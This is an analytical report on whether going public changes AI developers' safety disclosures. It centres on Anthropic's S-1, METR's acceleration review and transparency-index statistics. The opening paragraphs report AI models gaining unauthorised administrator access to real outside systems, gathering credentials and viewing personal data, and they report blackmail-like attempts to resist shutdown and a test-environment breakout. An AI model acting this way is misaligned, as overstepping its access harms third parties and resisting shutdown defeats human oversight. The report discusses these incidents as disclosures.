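Anthropic also described incidents in which four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). One model found a password and used it to become an administrator. It then collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. It also disclosed that AI models, its own among them, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail, including attempts to resist being shut down.

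Materiality probably explains much of the difference from Alphabet. Nearly all of Anthropic's revenue depends on Claude, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic's habits also matter, because it had warned about catastrophic risk for years before it went public.

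### Which of these facts were new

Anthropic's earlier reports had already covered most of the safety warnings in its S-1. In the summer, soon after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company disclosed a breakout from a test environment, which may overlap with the incidents in the S-1. It had also written about blackmail and the difficulty of monitoring models that stop describing their work.

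Anthropic was also already disclosing bad news voluntarily. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a 186-page report in which Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It published the report two and a half months after submitting its confidential S-1, so the prospect of selling shares evidently did not stop it from admitting a mistake.

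Most of the financial facts were new, and some are relevant to safety. Rijo reports that in the first amendment, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. This is a substantial disclosure because frontier developers say so little about computing power. It gives a rough idea of how much Anthropic expects its models or its customer base to grow, but not of how much computing went into any particular model.

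Anthropic was also direct about its plans, and its statements are at least as useful to people concerned about safety as to investors. By Mowshowitz's reading, the core of the business plan is to have AI improve AI, and Anthropic told investors that it would lose to rivals if it failed to achieve this. In the first amendment, Anthropic added that it had no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models entirely by itself without meaningful human oversight and understanding, even if this became technically possible, according to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese site DoNews. Anthropic was considering a change to its safety policy to preserve human control.

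### Whom the risk factors serve

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argued that Anthropic had informed the wrong people. He objected that the filing presents harms only as possible costs to the company. Chakravorti and Oxfam keep a register of 103 AI risks, which records who was harmed by each. By that standard, the S-1 has large gaps. Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once and does not mention deskilling, in which people lose abilities that they have handed over to a machine.

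Chakravorti proposes a second document, a Public Risk Statement, in which Anthropic would describe risks to everyone else. The company might have to explain, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time and authority to overrule it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Delaware law already requires such a company to report periodically on how it has served those people. Chakravorti says Anthropic's statements so far describe effort rather than results.

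Chakravorti's criticism is right about the purpose of an S-1, and it would apply to any company's. It is less fair to Anthropic's publications as a whole, because the company's risk reports and system cards are about harm to the public. Some of the examples also have little to do with Anthropic, such as a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged years before Claude existed. A Public Risk Statement would be most useful for harms that the existing reports neglect, such as deskilling, and at companies that publish less than Anthropic does.

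Mowshowitz makes almost the opposite complaint, that Anthropic played down the danger. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and mostly treated alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. The company seemed to want credit for a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible. Mowshowitz also thought it understated how much it would be willing to sacrifice for safety.

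Mills called the same document "unusually candid". The two judgements are compatible because Mills was comparing it with other companies' filings, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with what people at Anthropic say elsewhere. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. An investor who read only that AI "could" pose existential risks would probably have assumed a much lower probability.

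Anthropic does not seem to have answered either critic directly. Companies rarely argue in public about an S-1 while selling shares, since securities law restricts what they can say. Two passages in the S-1 serve as a partial reply. In a letter to shareholders, the founders wrote that they had started the company largely to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. In the risk factors, Anthropic warned that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer mild wording.

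### How Anthropic reported faster AI research in two places

Anthropic reported the same fact about how much AI was speeding up its research in both its safety documents and its securities filings within a few weeks, which allows a closer comparison of the two.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI that accelerates AI development. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that it can be met in two ways. The first is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that its models improve as much in one year as they would have in two. AI, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater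 acceleration.

This is a much harder test than making staff twice as productive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls at Anthropic, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Yet experiments still have to wait for training runs, and many produce nothing useful.

The table shows what each document disclosed about the acceleration.

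| Date in 2026 | Document | Disclosure | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report, public version | Acceleration of less than a factor of 2 | Everyone |
| August | Risk report, private version | Central estimate just below 2, and plausibly above 2 overall | METR |
| 26 October | S-1 | Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards | Everyone |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had failed to notice one in the past, and might "imminently" meet the threshold | Everyone |
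| 5 November | METR's assessment and review | Pace had about doubled by October; threshold plausibly crossed by July | Everyone, without most of the key evidence |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, though the judgement was uncertain | Everyone |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic had met the threshold, based on expected progress | Everyone |

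METR had also reviewed Anthropic's earlier risk reports. On 8 May, METR (2026) published an opinion on the automated research section of the February report, several weeks before Anthropic submitted its draft S-1. This kind of outside check therefore began while Anthropic was private and had no public share sale under way.

METR had much more access for the August report. According to Brinsa, from 12 August to 29 October it saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, and interviewed researchers. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

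In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought the public report had understated the acceleration. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. The public report's "less than 2" was literally true, but most readers would have imagined a lower number. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

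METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Either view is reasonable given the uncertainty. In its main analysis of benchmark scores, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Changing one assumption about how task difficulty is distributed moved the estimate anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9. After also considering other evidence, most of METR's team concluded that the pace had about doubled by October 2026. They subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the increase.

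On 6 November, four days before Anthropic announced its own decision, Ajeya Cotra went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), concluding from METR's report and the wording of the policy that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts.

### What METR could not publish

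According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, so readers cannot check it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to say where redactions mattered, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

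Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, replied on X. According to Brinsa, citing the Associated Press, McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to accelerate.

That is a better reason than usual for secrecy. If AI that speeds up AI research is dangerous, publishing instructions for it would make things worse. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider cannot tell how many of the redactions were necessary for safety. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026), who would have liked fewer redactions, endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would let legislators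 see the evidence without giving it to competitors, and it would work equally well on a private company.

The difference in subject matter is enough to explain why Anthropic redacted one METR review and not another, although the timing might suggest that it hid evidence because it was about to sell shares. In October it had redacted nothing from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it had the right to redact or even veto it. That review was fairly brief and based only on the internal version of the report, so it probably contained much less that a competitor could use.

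### What securities law added

On 10 November, in the second amendment, Anthropic said it had decided that it met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not because of "what we have observed from current models". It also deleted the first amendment's statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The day before, in the Mythos 5.2 system card, it had judged only that this model had not passed the threshold. Both statements can be true, since a company can expect to pass a threshold that its newest released model has not passed.

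Securities law probably affected the timing. Anthropic was about to sell shares, and investors who sue over a false statement in an S-1 do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Once Anthropic decided it met the threshold, leaving the old wording in place for another week would have been risky. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the public seems to have first learned of the decision from the S-1.

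The earlier change of wording also looks like the work of securities lawyers. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it "may not" notice an acceleration in time. A week later it added that this had already happened, which gives shareholders less reason to sue. SEC staff may have asked for the change, or Anthropic's lawyers may have made it unprompted. Outsiders might be able to find out which it was from mid-December, because the SEC normally publishes its correspondence with a company at least 20 business days after finishing a review.

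However, the threshold came from Anthropic's own policy, not from securities law. Anthropic wrote that policy, including the words "observe or expect", while it was private, and without it the company would have had no decision to report. The S-1 was also not the only pressure on Anthropic in those weeks. METR's access had ended on 29 October, and because Anthropic had the right to redact the assessment, it must have seen the conclusions before 5 November. New internal results could also have changed its mind. Anthropic had promised in the Mythos 5.2 card to publish more soon about trends in acceleration, and its next risk report was due by February 2027. The public would therefore probably have learned of the decision by then, perhaps with more explanation.

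The S-1 added almost nothing to the evidence. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR's list of redacted material includes forecasts for future models, and a decision about expected progress depends on that kind of evidence. An investor on 10 November knew the conclusion but could not see the reasons for it in either document.

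The decision matters to investors, which helps explain why Anthropic told them about it. At the threshold, the company plans under its policy to record all critical AI development and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees and models. It also plans to test alignment systematically and do ambitious research on security. These measures will cost money and could slow the company down.

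### OpenAI as the company that stayed private

A week after Anthropic's amendment, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's threshold applies to a model, while Anthropic's, in this case, applies to the progress of the whole company. Still, OpenAI published similar news through its usual safety reports while it was private and had no public S-1. This makes it more likely that Anthropic would have disclosed its news even if it had not been listing.

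The public does not know whether OpenAI has set money aside for the lawsuits against it, and has no audited figure for its computing commitments. SpaceX and Anthropic now disclose this sort of information. The clearest difference between the two listed companies and OpenAI is therefore in what they disclose about money and legal exposure, where securities law has specific requirements.

OpenAI is an imperfect comparison because it has also been preparing to list, and its lawyers presumably read its system cards with future shareholders in mind. By the autumn of 2026, none of the three companies was behaving like a private company with no plans to sell shares.

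### Why two listings are weak evidence

It is also hard to date the start of any effect of listing, because companies prepare in advance. Anthropic worked with SEC staff for more than five months before its shares traded. If legal caution changed what it published, the change could have started in June or earlier, while Anthropic still counted as private, and a comparison that begins on 19 November would not capture it. The data after that date cover only 16 days, which is too short for another risk report or an annual report.

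The listings coincided with the new laws, and the summer's rogue agents made every developer's incidents more newsworthy. Either change could have led to more disclosure even if both companies had stayed private.

xAI's case has an extra complication, because SpaceX bought it four months before listing. The purchase gave xAI a new parent with its own lawyers and a much larger business, and it came soon before or during the loss of many staff. If xAI's safety reports became better or worse in 2026, the merger would be as good an explanation as the listing.

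Both companies are also unusual among listed companies because outside shareholders cannot force them to publish more or less about safety. Musk controls SpaceX. Anthropic's seven founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of the board. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the last before trading began, kept this arrangement.

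## How much of the difference listing status explains

Listing status explains about 4 percent of the variance in the 2025 transparency index scores, less than a random division of the same companies would explain on average. Whether a company sells mainly to other businesses explains about 62 percent, although this may be partly because some of those companies make small models. Studies of pollution and workplace safety disagree about whether listed companies behave better than private ones. There is better evidence that companies change what they do when a rule requires them to include specific safety facts in their reports to investors.

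### The calculation for listed and private companies

The calculations in this section are original to this report and use the total scores that Wan and colleagues published for 13 companies, classed by their listing status in 2025.

| Status in 2025 | Scores out of 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Listed (5) | IBM 95, Google 41, Amazon 39, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 | 46.4 |
| Private (8) | Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Anthropic 46, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 | 37.1 |

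(Writer is an American company that sells AI to businesses, and Midjourney makes an image generator.)

The listed companies lead by 9.3 points. To judge whether that is a lot, we need to compare it with how much the scores vary in general:

1. The average of all 13 scores is 40.7. Subtracting it from each company's score, squaring the differences and adding them up gives 6,959, which measures the total spread.
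2. Now suppose that every company had scored exactly its group's average. The five listed companies would each be 5.71 points above 40.7 and the eight private ones 3.57 points below it. The same sum then gives 5 × 5.71² + 8 × 3.57², or about 265.
3. Dividing 265 by 6,959 gives 3.8 percent, the share of variance explained.

Listing status explains 4 percent of the variation in scores. The other 96 percent comes from differences between companies with the same status. Listed companies scored from 26 to 95, and private ones from 14 to 72.

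Listing status explains less of the difference than would be expected by chance. Picking five of the 13 companies at random and treating them as a group would explain one twelfth of the difference on average, or 8.3 percent.

The listed companies' lead also depends entirely on IBM, which accounts for 42 percent of the total spread. Without IBM, the listed average falls to 34.3, below the private companies' 37.1, and listing status explains less than 1 percent of the remaining variance. There is no good reason to exclude IBM, since it is a listed company and did disclose these things, but a lead that depends on one company is weak evidence that listing matters.

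Companies that refused to take part could also distort the comparison. Wan and colleagues name nine companies that they contacted but did not score, and five of them were listed: Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Microsoft and Nvidia. If all nine had scored 25, the average of the scored companies that did not write their own reports, the listed average would be 35.7 and the private average 33.1, and most of the gap would disappear. Their true scores could be higher or lower.

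Wan and colleagues made a similar comparison between established firms and start-ups, and reported an average of 35.6 for the start-ups. That figure does not match the published scores, which average 37.1 for the eight private companies, or 40.4 without xAI.

Five of the 13 companies are among the six in this comparison (Microsoft has no 2025 score). The two listed companies, Google and Meta, average 36.0, and the three private ones, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, average 31.7. Listing again explains about 4 percent of the variation in scores. On the overall scores from the AI Safety Index, the private companies are slightly ahead and listing explains about 2 percent. On the 17 transparency indicators closest to safety, the private companies are further ahead, averaging 7.7 against 4.5, and listing explains 11 percent. None of these figures means much, because randomly dividing five companies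 into two groups explains 25 percent on average.

### Other ways of grouping the same companies

The same calculation works for any other way of dividing the 13 companies. The last column excludes IBM to show how much each result depends on it.

| First group | Average of first group | Average of the rest | Share of variance explained | Share without IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Amazon) | 68.0 | 28.6 | 62% | 55% |
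| Wrote its own report for the index (7 companies) | 54.1 | 25.0 | 39% | 40% |
| Released its main model's weights (IBM, AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba) | 50.0 | 34.9 | 10% | 1% |
| Listed (5 companies) | 46.4 | 37.1 | 4% | 1% |
| Has its headquarters in the United States (9 companies) | 43.0 | 35.5 | 2% | 0% |
| Has large businesses besides AI models (the listed five and xAI) | 41.0 | 40.4 | 0% | 8%, with the first group lower |
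| *Average for a random division* | | | *8%* | *9%* |

The four companies that sell mainly to businesses stand out. Of the 715 possible groups of four among the 13 companies, only three, including this one, average 68 or more. But this is one of several groupings in the table, and if enough groupings are tried, one will look impressive by chance.

Wan and colleagues suggest a plausible reason for the result. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of its risks, so it wants to know about the training data and tests, whereas a person choosing a chatbot can do little with that information. The gap is especially large on the indicators about how companies built their models, where companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others.

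A company counts as selling mainly to businesses if it gives customers' software direct access to its model but has no consumer app for it. Amazon's place in this group is debatable because it serves so many consumers. If Amazon moved to the other group, the share explained would rise to 77 percent, because only the three highest scorers would remain in the business group.

The size of the models may be as important as the customers. IBM put the cost of its model at about $10 million and Writer at $7 million to $8 million, and no other company in the index disclosed a figure. Frontier models cost far more, and a company that has spent that much has more to lose by explaining how it built its model. Wan and colleagues note that the developers of the models thought to have used the most computing power were also the most secretive about it. Amazon's score supports this explanation. The company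 sells to businesses but competes with much larger developers than Writer or AI21 Labs, and it scored only 39, two points below Google. OpenAI would therefore not necessarily double its score by giving up its consumer business.

The 39 percent for writing one's own report is also hard to interpret, because willingness to write a report partly reflects willingness to disclose, which is what we are trying to explain.

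These groupings overlap, so their shares cannot be added. All four companies that sell mainly to businesses also wrote their own reports. Among the other nine, the three that wrote reports (Google, OpenAI and Meta) averaged 35.7 and the six that did not averaged 25.0. That gap of about 11 points is much smaller than the 29-point gap across all 13 companies.

Four of the five listed companies wrote their own reports, compared with three of the eight private ones, and this difference accounts for much of the listed companies' lead in transparency. The next table compares listed and private companies of the same kind.

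| | Listed average | Private average |
|---|---|---|
| Sells mainly to businesses | 67.0 (2 companies) | 69.0 (2) |
| Does not | 32.7 (3) | 26.5 (6) |
| Wrote its own report | 51.5 (4) | 57.7 (3) |
| Did not | 26.0 (1) | 24.8 (5) |

Listed companies are ahead in two rows and behind in two, and the gaps are small compared with the differences between rows. Some of these averages cover only one or two companies, so the table shows no obvious effect of listing but cannot rule out a modest one.

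Listed companies could disclose similar information even if their total scores differ. If securities law gave them common habits, they should tend to earn points on the same indicators. Wan and colleagues published the share of the 100 indicators on which each pair of companies had the same result. Pairs of listed companies matched on 59 percent of indicators on average, pairs of private companies on 62 percent, and mixed pairs on 63 percent. Without IBM, which matches few companies because it scored on nearly every indicator, the averages are 73, 62 and 69 percent. Google, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba may therefore resemble each other slightly, but this could also be because they are all very large technology companies.

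### How scores moved while listing status stayed the same

Companies differ in many ways besides listing status, so comparing them at one date makes its effect hard to isolate. Following the same companies over time controls for the differences that do not change. Researchers scored nine companies in both 2024 and 2025, but none listed or delisted in between, so these scores cannot show how transparency changes when a company's listing status does.

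| Company | Status in both years | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Listed | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | Private | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | Listed | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | Private | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | Listed | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | Private | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | Private | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | Listed | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | Private | 55 | 18 | −37 |

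The new and stricter indicators of 2025 probably caused part of the general decline. They applied to all nine companies, whose scores fell by 6 points on average. Meta's score fell by 29 points, 23 more than the average. Subtracting the average corrects only roughly for the new indicators, since a new question can be harder for one company than for another. But Meta lost points in all three groups of indicators (8 on what went into the model, 13 on the model itself and 8 on its use), so a few hard questions about one subject can't explain the whole drop.

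IBM and Meta, both listed, scored within 4 points of each other in 2024 but were 64 points apart a year later. A difference in listing status cannot explain that change. The private companies also moved apart, with Writer rising by 16 points and Mistral falling by 37.

These movements do not prove that listing has no effect, because a constant influence can exist alongside larger, changing ones. The average changes could support the argument that listing steadies a company's disclosure, but again only if IBM is included. The listed companies' scores fell by an average of 1.5 points with IBM and 12.3 points without it, while the private companies' scores fell by an average of 9.8 points.

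### Open weights

Releasing a model's weights appears to explain more of the difference than listing does, but this result also depends on IBM. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all released the weights of their main models and averaged 29.7, below the average for companies that kept theirs closed. Stanford CRFM describes this kind of openness as correlated with transparency but not sufficient for it.

The changes since 2024 suggest the same conclusion. Mistral's score fell by 37 points between 2024, when the model assessed had open weights, and 2025, when it was closed. Mistral also stopped writing its own report in 2025, so closing the model may account for only some of the fall. Meta's score fell by 29 points even though its weights were open in both editions.

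Open weights make some facts easier to disclose, or harder to hide. Only five of the 13 companies disclosed the size of their training data. Four of them had released their weights, and the fifth was Writer. This advantage mostly applies to facts about how a company built its model and helps little with disclosure about risks, where Meta scored one point out of five.

### Lawsuits over training data

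Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. Developers have good reason to fear these lawsuits, since Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle one. The low scores on training data fit this explanation, and only IBM named the sources of its licensed data.

But fear of lawsuits can't explain why some companies at risk disclose more than others. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all face copyright claims, but OpenAI disclosed less than the other three about how it acquired its data. Companies are also almost as secretive about computing power as about data, and competition is a better explanation for that, because no author or publisher can sue over how many chips a company used.

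Google and Meta earned more points on training data than OpenAI or xAI did, even though listed companies in principle have more to fear from these lawsuits. Listed companies usually have more money, and their share price can fall.

### Diversification

A company with many other businesses might care less about its reputation for AI safety, or might have more to lose from a scandal. The five listed companies all have large businesses besides AI, so in most cases diversification and listing are impossible to separate. The exception is xAI, which was private in 2025 but had already merged with the social network X. Together, xAI and the five listed companies average 41.0, almost the same as the specialists' 40.4.

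Diversification probably matters more for what a company must tell investors, which the index does not measure.

### Founding mission and leadership

Anthropic's founders started the company largely out of concern about the dangers of AI, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a mission to benefit humanity. These origins seem to affect which subjects the two companies disclose more than how much they disclose in total. Both did better than Google and Meta on risks, mitigations and monitoring, but neither is open about training data or computing power. IBM, which has no comparable founding story, outscored both.

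A developer's mission is also a poor explanation for changes in its score. OpenAI's stated mission was much the same in 2024 and 2025, but its score fell 14 points over that period.

Leaders can change more quickly. New people took charge of AI at Meta before it began publishing long safety reports in 2026, and xAI has published little under Musk. But Zuckerberg controlled Meta in all three years of the index, while its score rose from 54 to 60 and then fell to 31. So who controls a company can't fully explain its transparency, though the managers who decide what goes into its reports may explain much of it.

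Stanford HAI argues that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on incentives across the industry. The range of scores supports this. IBM satisfied all 34 indicators on what went into its model, while Midjourney and Mistral satisfied none, and nothing in the market forced these results. I think this view is right, but it doesn't explain why companies choose differently. IBM's customers are probably part of the reason, because IBM advertises its openness to them.

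A comparison of 13 companies cannot show which of these explanations is right, because there are almost as many plausible causes as companies and several causes occur together in the same companies. The calculation is better for ruling out a large effect of listing than for identifying what caused the differences.

### Evidence from other industries

Research on other industries can draw on far more companies and on results counted by government inspectors. Most of it measures how companies behave rather than what they disclose, but it could still show whether listing tends to make companies more careful about harm to other people.

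In *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* (2019; published in *The Review of Financial Studies* in 2020), Shive and Forster studied greenhouse gas emissions in the United States from 2007 to 2016. They matched 2,345 companies by hand to facilities in Environmental Protection Agency records and checked whether each company was listed in each year. They then compared listed and private companies, controlling for size, debt, industry, state and several other factors.

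Independent private companies, meaning those without private equity owners, emitted 33 percent less than comparable listed ones. Among the heaviest emitters, mostly power companies, the difference was 72 percent. Independent private companies also tended to face fewer EPA penalties, although this result was weaker. Companies owned by private equity funds polluted about as much as listed companies, so being private did not by itself explain the lower emissions.

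The difference in emissions remained when Shive and Forster paired each private company with a listed one of similar size in the same industry. It was smaller among electric utilities, whose output they could measure directly, and about half of it disappeared once they allowed for the age of the generators. Only 21 companies with emissions data switched between listed and private. Their emissions were generally lower while they were private, but Shive and Forster warn against reading much into this because a company that changes status usually changes in many other ways.

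They found that private companies that must file a 10-K, for instance because they have sold bonds to the public, emitted more than twice as much as other private companies. Filing a report is unlikely to make a company pollute, and the filers in the sample seem to be mostly the largest energy producers. But the result doesn't support the idea that having to file with the SEC makes a company cleaner.

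Workplace injuries show the opposite pattern. Liang, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*, found fewer injuries at listed companies than at comparable private ones. The raw difference is modest. In the paper's online appendix, the injury rate is 8.39 at listed companies, about 8 percent below the 9.10 at private ones. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to scrutiny. Newspapers write more about accidents at listed companies, and regulators inspect those companies more often outside the normal schedule and fine them more heavily. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones, as one would expect if press attention had been keeping them down.

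### What happens when a company goes public

A study of companies before and after listing would be more useful for judging xAI and Anthropic than a comparison of different companies. None of the research described here tracks what companies voluntarily publish before and after they list. The closest is *Production and Externalities* (Chen and Wittry, 2026), which followed American coal mines over four decades as their owners went from private to listed. It compared each mine with itself over time and excluded owners backed by private equity.

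After a listing, production at a mine rose 11 percent and safety violations rose 33 percent. Both increases began in the year of the listing and lasted. Violations per tonne of coal also rose, so the mines had become more dangerous as well as busier.

Chen and Wittry attribute this to a change in how owners control managers. A single large owner can watch what managers do, but when thousands of investors hold the shares, few find it worth the effort. The company then relies more on production bonuses, and managers cut corners to earn them. Consistent with this explanation, the increases were largest at companies where ownership had become most dispersed and at those that used bonuses more. They were smaller where the company had committed large investors or an independent board, and where unions were strong or safety enforcement was strict.

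The study also tested the explanation with an event that had little to do with any mine's safety record. In the mid-2010s, politicians made two large investors, a Californian pension fund and Norway's sovereign wealth fund, sell their shares in companies that mined coal for power stations. Companies that mined coal for steelmaking were exempt. Production and violations then rose at the companies that supplied power stations but not at the exempt ones. This makes it more likely that weaker shareholder oversight was the cause.

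On the other side, *Firm Ownership and Pollution* argues on theoretical grounds that small shareholders want a company to spend more on avoiding pollution than large ones do, because they lose less profit for the same improvement in air quality. Dispersed ownership should then lead to less harm, but only if small shareholders vote and their votes can affect the company's decisions.

### Putting safety records in financial reports

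The most encouraging result for supporters of disclosure comes from a rule in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act. The rule requires mine owners that report to the SEC to include their safety violations in their 10-Ks and 10-Qs, and to file an 8-K when an inspector finds an imminent danger. The government's mine safety agency already published the same records on its website, so the rule made no new information public.

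*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) measured what the financial report itself added by comparing mines whose owners reported to the SEC with mines whose owners did not. The first group had 151 owners, according to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that safety citations fell by about 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent at the mines under the new rule, relative to the others. It also reports that productivity fell by 0.9 percent, so some of the improvement probably cost money.

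Investors seem to have noticed the information only once it appeared in documents they read. When a company reported an imminent danger in an 8-K, mutual funds reduced their holdings by more than twice as much as when the news appeared only on the agency's website. The typical fall in the share price was also 1.4 percentage points larger.

Chen and Wittry found that listing made mines less safe, and Christensen and colleagues found that a disclosure rule for companies reporting to the SEC made mines safer. The two results are compatible because listing can pressure managers to produce more, while a specific safety rule can counteract that pressure.

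### What carries over to AI developers

The mine-safety rule is the most relevant of these examples, and AI so far has no equivalent. A listed AI developer has to tell investors about incidents and risk thresholds only when they are material. According to Crowell & Moring's *Mine Safety Disclosures to the SEC*, mine owners must report every event on the rule's list, material or not, even if the authorities later dismiss the citation. The specific rule seems to be what worked in mining, so it is unsurprising that listing without one explains a low share of the variance among AI developers.

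A similar disclosure rule for AI developers might have a weaker effect than the one for mines. Government inspectors visit mines and write the citations, so mine owners have little control over the count. AI developers mostly write and run their own safety tests. If they had to report every failure to investors, some might look for fewer failures, and the companies that tested most carefully would look worst. Injuries are also easier to count than a model's attempts to deceive its developer.

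The effect that Liang and colleagues found depends on listed companies getting more attention than private ones. That holds for ordinary factory owners but hardly for OpenAI, whose incidents made headlines around the world while it was private, so listing can't add much to the press attention it gets. Listing might make more difference for a smaller developer that few reporters follow.

Chen and Wittry's result depends on ownership becoming dispersed. That has happened only partly at SpaceX and Anthropic, where Musk and Anthropic's founders can still outvote everyone else on most matters. Neither company is likely to lose its main overseers as a coal company might. But if small shareholders wanted more spending on safety, as the theory predicts, they could not outvote the founders.

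AI developers face pressure to produce, as coal mines do. A developer that shortens its testing can release a model sooner, just as a mine manager who skips a safety check gets more coal out that day, and outsiders find it hard to see what either company skipped. If investors reward listed developers for frequent releases, testing could suffer even as the companies publish more. But private developers are under much the same pressure from their competitors and from the investors in their next funding round, so listing may add less pressure in AI than it did in coal.

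The research on pollution is the hardest to apply to AI developers. Shive and Forster's sample consisted largely of established companies whose emissions the government had measured for years, and many of the private ones were energy cooperatives owned by their customers. A private AI developer that needs billions of dollars from outside investors has little in common with a cooperative. It may be more like the companies owned by private equity funds, which polluted about as much as listed ones.
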